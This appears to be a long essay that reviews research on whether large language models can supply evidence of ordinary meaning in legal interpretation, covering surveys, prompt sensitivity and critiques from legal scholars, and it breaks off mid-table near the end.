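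In 2020, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey of 2,835 Americans recruited online. Some of them answered the question "Is X a vehicle?" for 25 objects. For a truck, 97 percent said yes, compared with 67 percent for a bicycle, 51 for a wheelchair, 32 for a skateboard, 26 for a baby stroller and 5 for crutches. All 25 percentages match whole numbers of people out of 73, which suggests that far fewer than 2,835 people judged each object. With a sample of 73, the margin of error is around ten points for most objects.

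### Why ask ordinary people

Engel and McAdams are not textualists, but they think judges of any interpretive school should want to know how people understand a word. They imagine a judge deciding whether the park rule covers bicycles. The judge finds an excellent study of how the town's residents understand "vehicle", but it is missing the pages that show whether 99 percent or 1 percent of them think the word includes a bicycle. Engel and McAdams doubt that any theory of interpretation would tell the judge not to bother looking for those pages.

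Engel and McAdams add that judges already make claims about usage, often on thin evidence. Justice Scalia once cited Jane Austen and Charles Dickens on the meaning of "accompany" in a federal statute from 1934. A survey is more direct because it records living speakers' answers. They also trusted Tobia's results because laypeople, law students and judges had given him similar answers.

But surveys are slow and expensive. Engel and McAdams sent GPT 42,500 requests over a couple of days for about $50. If GPT's answers matched those in Tobia's survey, a lawyer with an ordinary client could afford this kind of evidence.

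### Four wordings

OpenAI offered two suitable models at the time, and Engel and McAdams chose the weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They feared that GPT-4 had become more accurate by giving more weight to its best answer, and they wanted to see the less likely answers too. They asked the model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and treated the share of "yes" answers as a proxy for the share of the public that would say yes.

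One objection, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that the figure measures only how likely GPT is to say yes. Engel and McAdams correctly acknowledge this. The figure is a good proxy only to the extent that it matches the survey, and they tested that match with four wordings.

Engel and McAdams began with Tobia's question, "Is the following a vehicle?", and GPT's answers were much more uniform than the public's. GPT answered yes all 100 times for eleven objects, including the bicycle, and no all 100 times for three.

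They then used a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. GPT had to define "vehicle" and then classify the object. Its definitions read like dictionary entries, and its answers became even more certain, with twelve objects at 100 percent.

Next they told GPT that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked it what percentage had said yes, rather than asking it to answer the question itself. Its replies for a single object were scattered between 0 and 100, so the averages for nearly all the objects were close to the middle.

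Finally, they kept the question about other people but replaced the percentage with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". They reasoned that a model trained on language would handle ordinary words better than numbers. The averages came much closer to the survey for objects that most people call vehicles, but GPT still counted too many other objects as vehicles, such as toy cars and roller skates.

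Engel and McAdams compared the two sets of 25 scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between two distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so the first three wordings failed, with values of 0.0054, 0.0018 and 0.0019. The seven phrases gave 0.2798, and Engel and McAdams used that wording for the rest of their work. They acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two sets are the same.

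### A drone in the park

In Tobia's survey, 19 percent of people said that a drone is a vehicle. When Engel and McAdams asked GPT directly, the answer was yes more than 85 percent of the time. With the best wording, the seven phrases that passed the test, the average was still 76 percent, 57 points above the survey figure. A judge who relied on that wording would have called a drone a vehicle, contrary to what most people in the survey said.

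The wording could pass despite this error because the test pools the 25 scores on each side and compares how they are spread, rather than comparing them object by object. If GPT had swapped the scores for the truck and the crutches, the p-value would have been the same. The result therefore shows that GPT's scores covered roughly the same range as the public's. Engel and McAdams's charts are better evidence that the right objects were near the top, and they also show the errors lower down.

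When they then told GPT that the question arose because of a rule against vehicles in the park, its figure for the drone fell from 76 percent to 55. The figure fell to 41 percent when they also asked how people in the 1950s would have answered, and to 22 percent when the prompt described participants who first considered the general scope of the word in the 1950s and then applied it to the object, by analogy if the object did not yet exist.

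Engel and McAdams think these figures are useful because they show what the parties are really arguing about. If the answer is yes for today's meaning and no for the 1950s meaning, the lawyers should argue about which meaning counts. But this assumes that the figures track a difference in meaning, and no survey exists to check that. Tobia's participants considered only the word "vehicle", with no mention of a park or a date. The drop from 76 to 22 could reflect how English has changed, or it could be an effect of a longer and more complicated prompt.

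### Using the wording for another word

Engel and McAdams chose the seven phrases because they produced the answers closest to known survey results. But a court that already has a survey on "vehicle" doesn't need GPT to reproduce it. GPT would be most useful for words that nobody has surveyed, and for those words nobody can check whether the wording still works.

Engel and McAdams tried only four wordings and had a reason for the last, so luck is a smaller concern than if they had tried hundreds, one of which would probably have matched the survey by chance. The greater concern is that they chose and judged the wording on the same 25 objects, all of which tested one noun. A wording that suits "vehicle" might do badly with "landscaping", and worse with "physically restrained".

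Engel and McAdams say that nobody should use a prompt for this purpose until someone has tested it against a reliable benchmark. Three plausible prompts failed their test. They call the fourth "good enough" for now to justify some confidence, but they ask for more testing and recommend using GPT together with other evidence of meaning. If many wordings of a prompt produce the same answer, they think the side that disagrees should have to explain why but could still win.

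This is reasonable advice, but one of Engel and McAdams's own experiments suggests that the wording doesn't transfer easily. To test whether GPT's answers would change with the purpose of the park rule, they gave it six purposes, including preventing accidents, reducing noise and protecting the lawns. When they added a purpose to the seven-phrase wording that had passed the test, GPT classified so many objects as vehicles that they found the results unconvincing. They then added a chain-of-thought step, although a chain-of-thought prompt had failed against the survey, and the results became "much more plausible". They had no survey for this experiment, so they relied on their own sense of what people would say, which the benchmark was supposed to replace.

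They also tried five different rules and noticed that GPT tended to count more objects as vehicles under criminal rules. A bicycle scored 82 percent under a rule that increases the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle. American courts have a principle called lenity, under which they read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor, so a model with the opposite tendency would be a poor guide. Engel and McAdams guess that the training text may reflect American attitudes to punishment. Again, no survey shows whether the public shares this tendency.

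Measured against Tobia's survey, GPT's errors are mostly cases of calling too many things vehicles. If the same were true for other words, a low score from GPT would be better evidence than a high one. To find out, researchers would need survey answers on many other terms, like those on 138 insurance disputes that Purushothama and colleagues used. Kruse later simulated Tobia's participants with GPT-4o, giving each a realistic demographic profile, and found no significant difference from the real answers (p = 0.915). This result doesn't remove the need for other surveys, because Kruse tested the same word against the same survey, whose results had by then been public for years and could have been in the model's training text.

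### Eight court decisions as a benchmark

A researcher could also compare a model with judges instead of the public. In *Beyond Words*, a law student's note, Scher (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, with the judges in eight decisions from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Scher tested whether the model could tell when a text is ambiguous, meaning that it can reasonably be read in more than one way.

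Scher searched for decisions between January 2023 and January 2025 in which the interpretation decided the case, the court said outright whether the text was ambiguous, and the disputed text was short enough to show GPT-4 Turbo. He had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 100 paraphrases of the question in each case, and GPT-4 Turbo answered each one with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Scher multiplied the five most probable numbers by their probabilities and added the results, rather than using the single number the model printed. He treated an average near 0 or 100 as a finding that the text was clear, and one nearer the middle as a finding of ambiguity, though he gave no exact cutoff.

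| Case | Disputed point | Court majority | GPT-4 Turbo's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | Is waiting for a security check "time of authorized attendance" at work? | Ambiguous | 66 |
| *Gonzales* | Does "function or duty" cover only duties an official cannot delegate? | Clear | Over 99 |
| *Leuthauser* | Is an airport screener an "investigative or law enforcement officer"? | Clear | 32 |
| *M&T Farms* | Is selling the partners' crops "farming activity"? | Ambiguous | 98 |
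| *Toledo* | Does "charged with" in a treaty include non-formal charges? | Clear | 43 |
| *Paulson* | Does "on the date of the decedent's death" apply to "receive" as well as "have"? | Clear | Almost always yes |
| *Scheu* | Did a man who dragged a woman into a cornfield "abduct" her? | Clear | 99 |
| *Trumbull* | Does a Glock with 17 rounds accept a "large capacity magazine"? | Ambiguous | 100 |

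The model differed from the court in four of the eight cases: *Leuthauser*, *M&T Farms*, *Toledo* and *Trumbull*. (One sentence in Scher's note counts five matches, but his table and discussion give four.)

Eight cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if they were a random sample, four matches out of eight would be consistent with a true agreement rate from about 16 to 84 percent. Calling every text clear would have matched the court five times, one more than GPT-4 Turbo did. The judges also disagreed about ambiguity in *Gonzales*, *Paulson* and *Trumbull*, so the benchmark in those cases is only the majority's opinion.

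The score also depends on what counts as a match. *Paulson* counts as one because both the court and the model found the text clear, but they read it in opposite ways. The court applied the date only to "have", partly because of a comma and a grammar rule that judges use, while GPT-4 Turbo applied it to both verbs. *M&T Farms* counts as a mismatch, even though the court eventually reached the model's answer, "yes", by deferring to a federal agency. The *Trumbull* question didn't test ambiguity, because "large capacity" could mean more than 10 rounds or more than 15, and a 17-round magazine exceeds both limits.

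These few cases are enough to show that GPT-4 Turbo could be very unstable. In *Buero*, *Leuthauser* and *Toledo*, its scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100 depending on the paraphrase. *Buero* counts as a match because the average was 66, but some wordings produced a confident yes and others a confident no. A judge who typed in only one of those wordings would have seen no sign that the text was ambiguous.

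Scher's comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary meaning because courts use precedents, neighboring provisions and deference to agencies, none of which an ordinary speaker would think of. A model could therefore match the public perfectly and still disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

### When a single answer hides a disagreement

Scher also worries that a judge whose dictionaries conflict, as Newsom's did on "landscaping", might ask a chatbot, receive one definition and never consider whether the text is ambiguous, with two reasonable meanings. He calls this false clarity and presents it as a risk, citing no case in which it has happened.

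A judge who treats an ambiguous text as clear could change who wins, because some legal rules apply only when a text is ambiguous. In *M&T Farms* and *Trumbull*, the court deferred to an agency's reading because it found the text ambiguous. Lenity similarly resolves ambiguity in favor of criminal defendants. If the judge treats the text as clear, the agency or the defendant loses that advantage without anyone having argued about it.

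Engel and McAdams illustrate the same concern with numbers. If a model has a 51 percent chance of giving one meaning and a 49 percent chance of giving another, a judge who asks once will probably get the first and won't learn that the second was almost as likely. With three meanings at 35, 33 and 32 percent, even the most likely one comes up only about a third of the time. They therefore asked every question 100 times.

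Repeating a question isn't enough to show how much people disagree, though. A third of Tobia's participants said that a bicycle is not a vehicle, but all 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the direct question were that it is. Asking how many people would say yes is a better approach, because the question then allows for disagreement. But GPT could also be badly wrong about which side most people are on, as it was with the drone.

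### Whether a count of opinions can settle a case

Pruss and Allen argue that even a perfect count would not be enough. They assume for the sake of argument that a model could match public opinion very closely, so better prompts and newer models wouldn't resolve their objection.

Pruss and Allen start from the fact that a judge has to apply a general rule to a particular case. As their stroller example shows, the words of the rule are not enough to decide the case. The judge must therefore choose which definition to use, whether to read the word broadly or narrowly, how much context to consider, and perhaps which harms the rule is meant to prevent. Their crucial premise is that these choices involve value judgments, which can't be derived from facts about usage alone. If they are right, a count of opinions, whether from people or from a model that imitates them, can inform the decision but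 cannot settle it.

GPT gave the drone, for example, 76, 55, 41 or 22 percent, depending on whether the question mentioned the park and the 1950s. Even if each figure exactly matched what a survey would find, the judge would still have to decide on other grounds which survey to follow.

Pruss and Allen also object on political grounds that using crowdsourcing to decide what the law means would not make the law more democratic. Voters elect legislators to write the rules, and people who answer a survey about the word "vehicle" are not voting on who may enter the park.

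A textualist can reply that the legislature already made the value judgment when it chose the word. On this view, a judge who asks what the rule ought to cover, rather than how the public understands "vehicles", is making a new choice instead of respecting the legislature's. Justice Kavanaugh gave a version of this reply in his *Bostock* dissent. He accepted that a ban on vehicles would literally cover a baby stroller, but wrote that "no good judge would interpret the statute that way", because the word's ordinary meaning does not include strollers. He also argued that judges who depart from ordinary meaning deprive citizens of fair notice of the law. Tobia found that 74 percent of people said a stroller is not a vehicle, which supports Kavanaugh on that example.

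Engel and McAdams defend counting on grounds that don't depend on textualism. They agree that interpretation includes value judgments, such as how well informed the imagined reader of a statute should be. But they argue that once a judge has chosen a reader, how that reader would understand the words is a question of fact. They accept that a judge who cared only about justice, and not about the text, could ignore the evidence, but they think this would no longer be judging in the usual sense.

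These replies show that a count is relevant, which is compatible with Pruss and Allen's conclusion that it can't settle a case. Engel and McAdams come close to accepting that conclusion when they discuss small differences between scores. A researcher can make almost any difference statistically significant by asking GPT enough times. They calculate that 20,000 answers per question would be enough for the difference between 81 and 82 percent. So they treat the question of how large a difference must be to matter as legal, not statistical. The same is true of the bicycle's 67 percent. A survey can't determine whether agreement by two thirds of the public is enough to fine a cyclist, or whether a criminal rule should require more agreement than an insurance policy.

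How much this matters depends on how divided people are about the cases that reach a court. In Tobia's survey, at least 80 percent of people agreed about 14 of the 25 objects, and a judge's values would have little effect on those cases. People are likely to go to court over objects like the other 11, which include the bicycle, the wheelchair and the skateboard.

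## Five contract questions in 2,000 wordings: Hoffman, Arbel and Choi

A court reading a contract usually wants to know what the parties meant by it, which may differ from what the public would understand. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed that judges use LLMs to work out what the parties meant. Their title has become the name for using an LLM's answers to interpret a contract, statute or other legal text.

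Arbel and Hoffman treat interpretation as a prediction of what the parties would have said about the disputed phrase when they signed. By the time of a lawsuit, both sides have a reason to remember what they meant in their own favor. Some courts therefore stick to the contract's words and look them up in dictionaries. Others also hear evidence about phone calls, negotiations and trade customs, which may get closer to the truth but costs more and gives the parties more to fight over.

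Their main example of a laborious search for plain meaning comes from Hurricane Katrina. Homeowners in New Orleans argued that the "flood" exclusion in their insurance policies didn't apply to water from levees that had failed because of negligence. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before it ruled for the insurers, and critics still accused it of favoring business.

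Arbel and Hoffman argue that an LLM is "good enough" for many such cases. They ask whether a model can come close to what courts decide, at a lower cost and in a way that others can repeat. The lower cost matters to them because many people can't afford to litigate a contract. They don't claim to have shown that the model's answers are correct, because in most contract disputes nobody knows what the parties intended.

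In one of their cases, Jennie and Mark Famiglio had signed a prenuptial agreement that entitled her to a payment. The amount depended on how long they had been married when either of them filed "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage". She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The first filing entitled her to $2.7 million and the second to $4.2 million. A Florida appeals court held that the first filing set the payment. It compared the clause to a golf course's rule that players must stop when "a thunderstorm approaches", which everyone takes to mean the first storm. GPT-4, given the agreement, chose the second filing. Arbel and Hoffman thought the model gave a better sense of how probable each reading was than the court's golf example did.

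### Twenty wordings for one royalty dispute

Arbel and Hoffman knew that models are sensitive to the prompt and that a lawyer could get a favorable answer by asking a leading question. They tried a remedy on a 1961 contract between Duke Ellington and his record company. The two sides had agreed to split royalties equally after third parties in foreign markets took their fees. Decades later the company, by then part of EMI, used its own affiliates abroad and deducted their fees before paying Ellington's estate. His grandson sued. The contract also bound the company's "other affiliates", and the case depended partly on whether that phrase included companies that became affiliates after 1961. New York's highest court held that it unambiguously did not.

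Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 the background and a sample question and had it write 20 versions. They asked three models each version ten times at a temperature of 1, for 200 answers per model. The most common reading included the later affiliates, while the court's reading excluded them. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, gave answers somewhat more favorable to EMI.

The sample question may have influenced this result. It asked whether the phrase "naturally" includes only existing affiliates or "potentially" includes later ones. The second option is much easier to accept, since almost any open-ended phrase could include something more. If GPT-4 kept that contrast when it wrote the other versions, all 20 favored the second option, and combining them would not have removed the bias. Arbel and Hoffman concede that their prompts aren't neutral, but point out that lawyers' briefs and jury instructions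 aren't either.

### Choi's much larger test

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi raised the number of wordings a hundredfold in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He tested "off-the-shelf" models, meaning general-purpose ones not adapted to legal interpretation. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi took five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman and generated 2,000 rewordings of each, or 10,000 in all. He found considerable sensitivity to prompt wording across various models, training methods and ways of turning a model's output into an answer.

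The extra wordings matter more than extra repetitions would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers "yes" to 70 percent of all possible wordings of a contract question and "no" to the rest, and that it always gives the same answer to the same wording. A researcher who tries 20 random wordings can estimate that 70 percent with a margin of error of about 20 points. Asking each one ten times doesn't narrow the margin, because the ten answers are identical. With 2,000 wordings, the margin shrinks to about two points.

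If the average is 70 percent "yes", give or take two, another researcher who tried another 2,000 wordings would get nearly the same figure. But a judge who types in a single wording still has a 30 percent chance of getting "no". If the judge then repeats that wording ten times, as Newsom did with "physically restrained", all ten answers will be "no" and the judge will feel quite sure.

Another model could have the same average by answering "yes" seven times out of ten to every wording. Repeating one question would reveal this model's uncertainty, and rewording the question would add nothing. Because the two models need different precautions, anyone who reports an average should also report how the answers vary from wording to wording. GPT-4 Turbo's average for *Buero* in Scher's test hid this kind of variation.

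### Is averaging a remedy?

Arbel and Hoffman had already suggested something close to averaging. They advise a judge who suspects a leading prompt to have the model write competing prompts, look at the overall trend in the answers, and publish the variation. This is much better than asking once. In the invented example, a lawyer who wants a "no" and tries ten wordings at random has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one. Requiring both sides to report the result over a large common set of wordings would remove most of that opportunity.

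Using many paraphrases would not remove all discretion over the wording, because somebody has to write them. There is no natural population of ways to ask whether later affiliates count, as there is of voters for a pollster to sample. Two sets of 2,000 paraphrases, written by different models from different sample questions, could each have a narrow margin of error and still disagree. The parties would then argue about the sample question, but that would at least be a single, visible argument, and judges are used to arguments about how to frame a question.

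Averaging also doesn't remove errors that most of the wordings share. Engel and McAdams averaged 100 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the result still overestimated how many people would call a drone a vehicle. More answers, or more paraphrases of the same question, would only have produced a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

Arbel and Hoffman could make the more basic reply that they never promised perfect stability. Purushothama and colleagues summarize them as claiming that LLMs only have to be more robust to misuse than the alternatives. Judges aren't very consistent either. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which judges overestimated how many other judges would agree with their reading of a contract. If two judges read the same clause in opposite ways, the result depends on which of them hears the case, which is also a form of instability.

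Choi's finding removes much of the support for that comparison but doesn't refute it, because nobody has put 2,000 versions of a contract question to judges. Arbel and Hoffman wanted a method that anyone could repeat, but a model's reading can be reliably repeated only by someone who copies the original prompt word for word. Litigants can also exploit variation across prompts more easily than variation among judges, because they usually can't choose their judge but can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon for a few dollars.

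### Changing the model, the training or the way of reading the answer

Choi found prompt sensitivity in various models, so a judge may not escape it by choosing a better one. Arbel and Hoffman wrote that more sophisticated models tend to converge on the same meaning, but in one of their own cases two leading models differed. In that case, New York City had agreed in 1924 to build and run a sewage plant for an upstate village, to protect the city's drinking water. By the 1970s the community had outgrown the plant, and the question was whether the city had to build more capacity.

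New York's highest court said no. Arbel and Hoffman gave the old contract to GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4's answer strongly opposed the court's view and cited a section about future growth that the court had neglected. Claude 2's answer was more favorable to the court's view and interpreted the same language as implying only a reasonable obligation. A judge who consulted just one of them could have found support for either ruling, depending on the model.

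Those models are now old. In an American Arbitration Association interview, *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman said that he and Arbel had worked on the article "so many generations ago". Newer models may well agree more often, though Choi's 2025 results can't show whether they do. But a judge who asks one model once can't tell from its answer whether another would agree, so Arbel and Hoffman's advice to consult several models still holds.

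Choi found this instability across training methods, so judges are unlikely to avoid it by using a model from before the training that rewards helpful answers and turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Few judges could use such a model anyway, because the products they use are finished chatbots. Companies also keep retraining these chatbots, so readers need the exact version of the model as well as the prompt to repeat a judge's query.

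The third choice, how to read the output, is the easiest to overlook, because a judge who queries a model just reads the reply. Researchers can read the output in several ways, and Arbel and Hoffman used at least four.

For the *Famiglio* prenup, Arbel and Hoffman looked at the probabilities of individual words. They gave the agreement to davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, and it began its answer with "The". For the next word, "second" was more probable than "first". Arbel and Hoffman warn against treating these probabilities as a direct measure of the model's preference between the two filings. The sentence could have continued "The first filing would not control", in which case a high probability for "first" would have supported the second filing. They note that a multiple-choice question with a one-word answer would give a clearer measure.

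In a burglary insurance case, Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 to state its confidence. It gave a 90 percent probability that policyholders would expect payment for a burglary they could prove an outsider committed. Arbel and Hoffman explain that the model printed "90%" because this was the most likely continuation of the text, and they cite research showing that models are usually overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. They recommend comparing such numbers with each other instead of trusting any single one.

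For the Ellington contract they counted answers. For the flood exclusion they didn't ask a question at all. They used programs that convert a phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with related meanings get similar lists. They then measured the distance between the exclusion clause and phrases such as "heavy rainfall", with this formula:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

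Here **a** and **b** are the two lists. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Man-made and natural floods were about equally close to the clause, which supported the court. Arbel and Hoffman admit that the method is fragile, and they averaged ten embedding programs to make the results more stable. They also acknowledge that it measures relatedness of any kind. "Fire" was closer to the flood exclusion than "tears of joy", possibly because people insure against both fire and flood, even though the exclusion clearly doesn't cover fires.

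Choi found that changing the output method didn't remove the sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether some of the sensitivity reported in LLM tests in general comes from how researchers score answers rather than from the models. If so, a judge who reads whole replies might see less of it than a researcher who reads one word's probability, but the judge would have to decide whether a qualified paragraph amounts to a yes.

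A model's numerical score can be hard to interpret. In *Trident*, a group that had borrowed $56 million wanted to repay early after interest rates fell, but the loan agreement said they "shall not have the right to prepay". California law let the borrowers bring in outside evidence only if the contract was "reasonably susceptible" to their reading. Arbel and Hoffman gave three models the agreement. The models' average score for the borrowers was about 41 out of 100, and Arbel and Hoffman concluded that the dominant reading favored the lender.

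But they describe the question in two ways: as how likely it was that the parties intended to allow early repayment, and as whether the language was reasonably susceptible to that reading. A score of 41 is a modest "no" to the first question but closer to a "yes" to the second, since a reading with a 41 percent chance of being right is hardly unreasonable. A court could therefore exclude or admit the borrowers' evidence on the same score, depending on which question it took the models to be answering.

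### The two gaps

The most extensive criticism of the proposal is *Generative Misinterpretation*, by the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026). They argue that any empirical method of interpretation has to close two gaps before a court can rely on it.

The reliability gap is about whether the method gives consistent results. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare a chatbot query to a consumer survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The answer might be fascinating, but a second survey would probably come out differently. To support the comparison, they reexamined the proponents' own cases. They used the Famiglio prenup to examine the effect of changing the model and prompt, Newsom's landscaping question to examine randomness, and the Katrina exclusion to examine how researchers had set up the measurement. Small changes could alter the answers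 dramatically, often by enough to change who would win.

The epistemic gap concerns whether the method measures the right thing. Their example is a survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers for the surface temperature of the sun. Even with a huge sample and a perfect design, the survey would measure only what cereal buyers believe. Similarly, an LLM's answer about a contract needs a demonstrated connection to how the relevant people use and understand the language.

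If Choi had found the same answer in all 2,000 wordings, he would have closed the reliability gap for those questions but not the epistemic gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues make the same point about Arbel and Hoffman's word probabilities, which measure the model precisely but come with no explanation of why those measurements are evidence of meaning. They reject four explanations that proponents offer: the amount of training text, statistical measures of the output, the persuasiveness of the answers, and the supposed predictability of an algorithm.

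They discuss two older methods, trademark surveys and corpus linguistics, as examples of how this kind of evidence can gain weight in law. The comparison helps show what LLMs lack. In a trademark case, the legal question is often whether shoppers would confuse two brands, so a survey of shoppers asks the people whose reactions matter. The other side can hire an expert to attack the sample or the questions. Corpus linguistics is less directly connected to meaning, but its searches find sentences that real people wrote, and an opponent can read them and run a new analysis, as scholars did after the mask-mandate ruling.

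An opponent can also reword a chatbot prompt and show that the answer changes. This adversarial testing can expose unreliability, but it can't show the court which answer is closer to what people mean, because neither answer comes with sentences or survey responses to support it. Deciding between them requires an outside benchmark.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a larger study, in which a researcher named Chen, inspired by Newsom's opinions, sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader". Okediji, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, says the research shows that LLMs do not currently interpret texts the way people do.

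### Arbel and Hoffman hide some contract terms

Arbel and Hoffman have responded to the epistemic objection with a new experiment. In *Contract MadLibs*, a post from the summer of 2026, Hoffman says critics had told them no experiment could show whether a model's reading was correct, because nobody has access to the true meaning. He admits the objection stumped them at first. Their 2024 article had compared models with courts, and a court can misread what the parties intended.

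They solved the problem by choosing terms whose wording they already knew. They took three signed agreements: a talent agency's deal with a touring rapper, a lawyer's fee agreement, and a bottle maker's contract with a tea company. They removed one negotiated term from each and wrote a dispute that the missing term would have settled. Participants read the rest of the contract and tried to identify which of four options the parties had written, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

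About 465 lay readers were right roughly half the time. Practicing lawyers mostly did better, and the LLMs were right 88 percent of the time. On the bottle contract, however, lawyers scored 37.5 percent and lay readers 61.6 percent. Many lawyers chose the arrangement they thought was standard in the industry, but the parties had agreed to something else.

The models might have been relying on the same kind of general knowledge. To check, Arbel and Hoffman told them that the contract had accidentally been left out and asked them to guess. Accuracy fell to 68 percent, which was still 43 points above chance, compared with 63 points above chance when the models had the contract. In another check, they rewrote the surrounding contracts to favor the other party, and accuracy fell to 60 percent, which suggests that the models were using the contract text. In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts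 from company filings, accuracy was 87 percent overall but only 61 percent for indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate heavily.

This is progress on the epistemic gap, at least for contracts. It is the first of Arbel and Hoffman's tests in which a model could be plainly wrong about what the parties had agreed. Hoffman also lists the test's weaknesses. The parties had thought about the hidden terms and written them down, so traces may have survived elsewhere in the contract, while a real gap, which nobody thought about, might leave no traces. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed the usual market terms, so when a deal is unusual, agreement among models is weak confirmation that they are right.

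The experiment doesn't resolve Choi's concern, though, because high accuracy on a four-option question is weak evidence of how often a model's answer would change under another 2,000 wordings, particularly in a litigated case where the text gives less guidance. The result also transfers poorly to statutes, because the benchmark is what two parties wrote, while a judge looking for ordinary meaning needs to know what the public understands.

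Hoffman proposes that each side run its own query and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and that the judge then weigh the results. He and Arbel also suggest a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties name a model in advance, as contracts already name the state whose law applies. This would settle which model to use, but the parties could still dispute the prompt unless the clause also fixed its wording, which is difficult when they don't know what they will later disagree about. People who have to obey a statute also have no opportunity to negotiate such a clause.

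### A classifier as the alternative

Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism completely and offer their own product, a classifier called Arbitrus, as the solution. A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "covered" or "not covered", rather than composing an answer in prose. Kieffaber et al. report that Arbitrus was perfectly consistent across all the rewordings in their "mini-Choi test" and produced no hallucinations.

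The builders of Arbitrus stand to gain from this result, so it needs an independent test on a full set of rewordings. The absence of hallucinations is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that only chooses a category cannot invent a court case, though it can still choose the wrong category.

Kieffaber et al. go further and argue that the highest aim of a judge is "amendable consistency", which makes Choi's test the defining test of judicial qualification. Consistency has value in law, because people in the same position should get the same ruling, and a consistent error is easier to find and correct than a random one. But a program that answered "not covered" to every question would get a perfect score on Choi's test. To show that Arbitrus is better than that program, its builders would have to compare its answers with something other than its own answers to the same question.

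## The Georgetown test: 138 insurance disputes and nine forms of question

Purushothama and colleagues, three of the four based at Georgetown University, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, asking about each dispute in nine forms, and compared the answers with a survey of 1,338 American English speakers. They first presented the work in a one-page workshop paper, *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), and then in full at a conference in Montreal in June 2026.

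### Two edits to Newsom's questions

In a much smaller earlier test, Waldon and colleagues examined whether a judge who is careful about method could still steer a model by accident. They used Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, with a low temperature and a fixed seed. Its answers to Newsom's own questions resembled the ones he had received. One answer was that installing an in-ground trampoline could be "a form of landscaping", although "hardscaping" was more accurate.

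Waldon and colleagues then added a sentence to the trampoline question: "If not, what would you call it?" Ministral now answered that the job is "not typically considered" landscaping and offered other names for it, such as "recreational structure installation". They describe the added sentence as neutral. That description is a bit generous, because the sentence asks for more only if the answer is no, and training that rewards helpfulness could well push a model toward the answer that calls for a further response. But a judge could easily add the sentence without noticing that it might affect the answer.

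Waldon and colleagues asked what kinds of meanings ordinary English associates with "physically restrained". Ministral listed six, the last of which was feeling held back "emotionally or psychologically". They say this clearly contradicts the first answer, but it is a weaker example than the trampoline because the new answer still began with being held back "by physical means", and a figurative sense at the bottom of a list would have been little help to the prosecutor in *Deleon*.

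Lee and Egbert had changed the answer more crudely. They told ChatGPT that its "yes" on the trampoline was wrong, asked the original question again, and got the reply that landscaping typically doesn't include such work. Waldon and colleagues concede that no judge would print that exchange in an opinion, but their own edits are more worrying because they would look harmless in print.

Still, they searched for edits that worked, used one small model, and reported only one answer to each edit. They call the exercise a proof of concept. To measure how often rewording changes an answer, researchers had to choose the rewordings in advance and apply them to many disputes.

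### The disputes and the models

The 138 disputes come from a survey that Waldon published with three other coauthors in 2023. The four wrote the disputes by hand, based on 46 scenarios from real policies. In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his GPS system. Participants judged whether the policy covered the claim, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each dispute received about 30 answers.

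Courts often read insurance policies for ordinary meaning too. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* describes a long-standing Colorado rule that a policy's words have their plain and ordinary meaning unless the policy expressly shows that the parties intended another. But a statutory case would also involve neighboring sections and earlier decisions. The people who wrote the disputes don't claim that the disputes are typical even of insurance litigation.

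Fourteen of the 15 models have open weights, so anyone can download them and read off their probabilities. They include eight versions of Meta's Llama 3, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. The other model was GPT-4, in a version from June 2023. These are not the best models available in 2026, and none was a "reasoning" model, which generates intermediate steps before it answers.

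Most of the models Purushothama and colleagues tested had only pretraining, or pretraining and instruction tuning. They chose these because the best way to test Newsom's argument from the training data is to use models that have had the text and little else. If these models fail, a mass of text isn't enough by itself. A current chatbot might still do better because of its later training, but its defenders would need a different argument from Newsom's.

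### One trampoline in nine forms

To illustrate the nine forms, Purushothama and colleagues use a simplified version of *Snell*, which isn't one of the 138 disputes. A family sues John, a contractor insured for his "landscaping" work, over an in-ground trampoline. In each form, the researchers ask the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping", and then ask whether John is covered.

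The table gives the nine questions in shortened form, with the answers that a consistent reader must give. The last column shows how often, across all 15 models and the 138 real disputes, a model's judgment on that form was the opposite of its judgment on most of the nine forms.

| Form | Question | Answer if covered | Answer if not covered | Against the majority |
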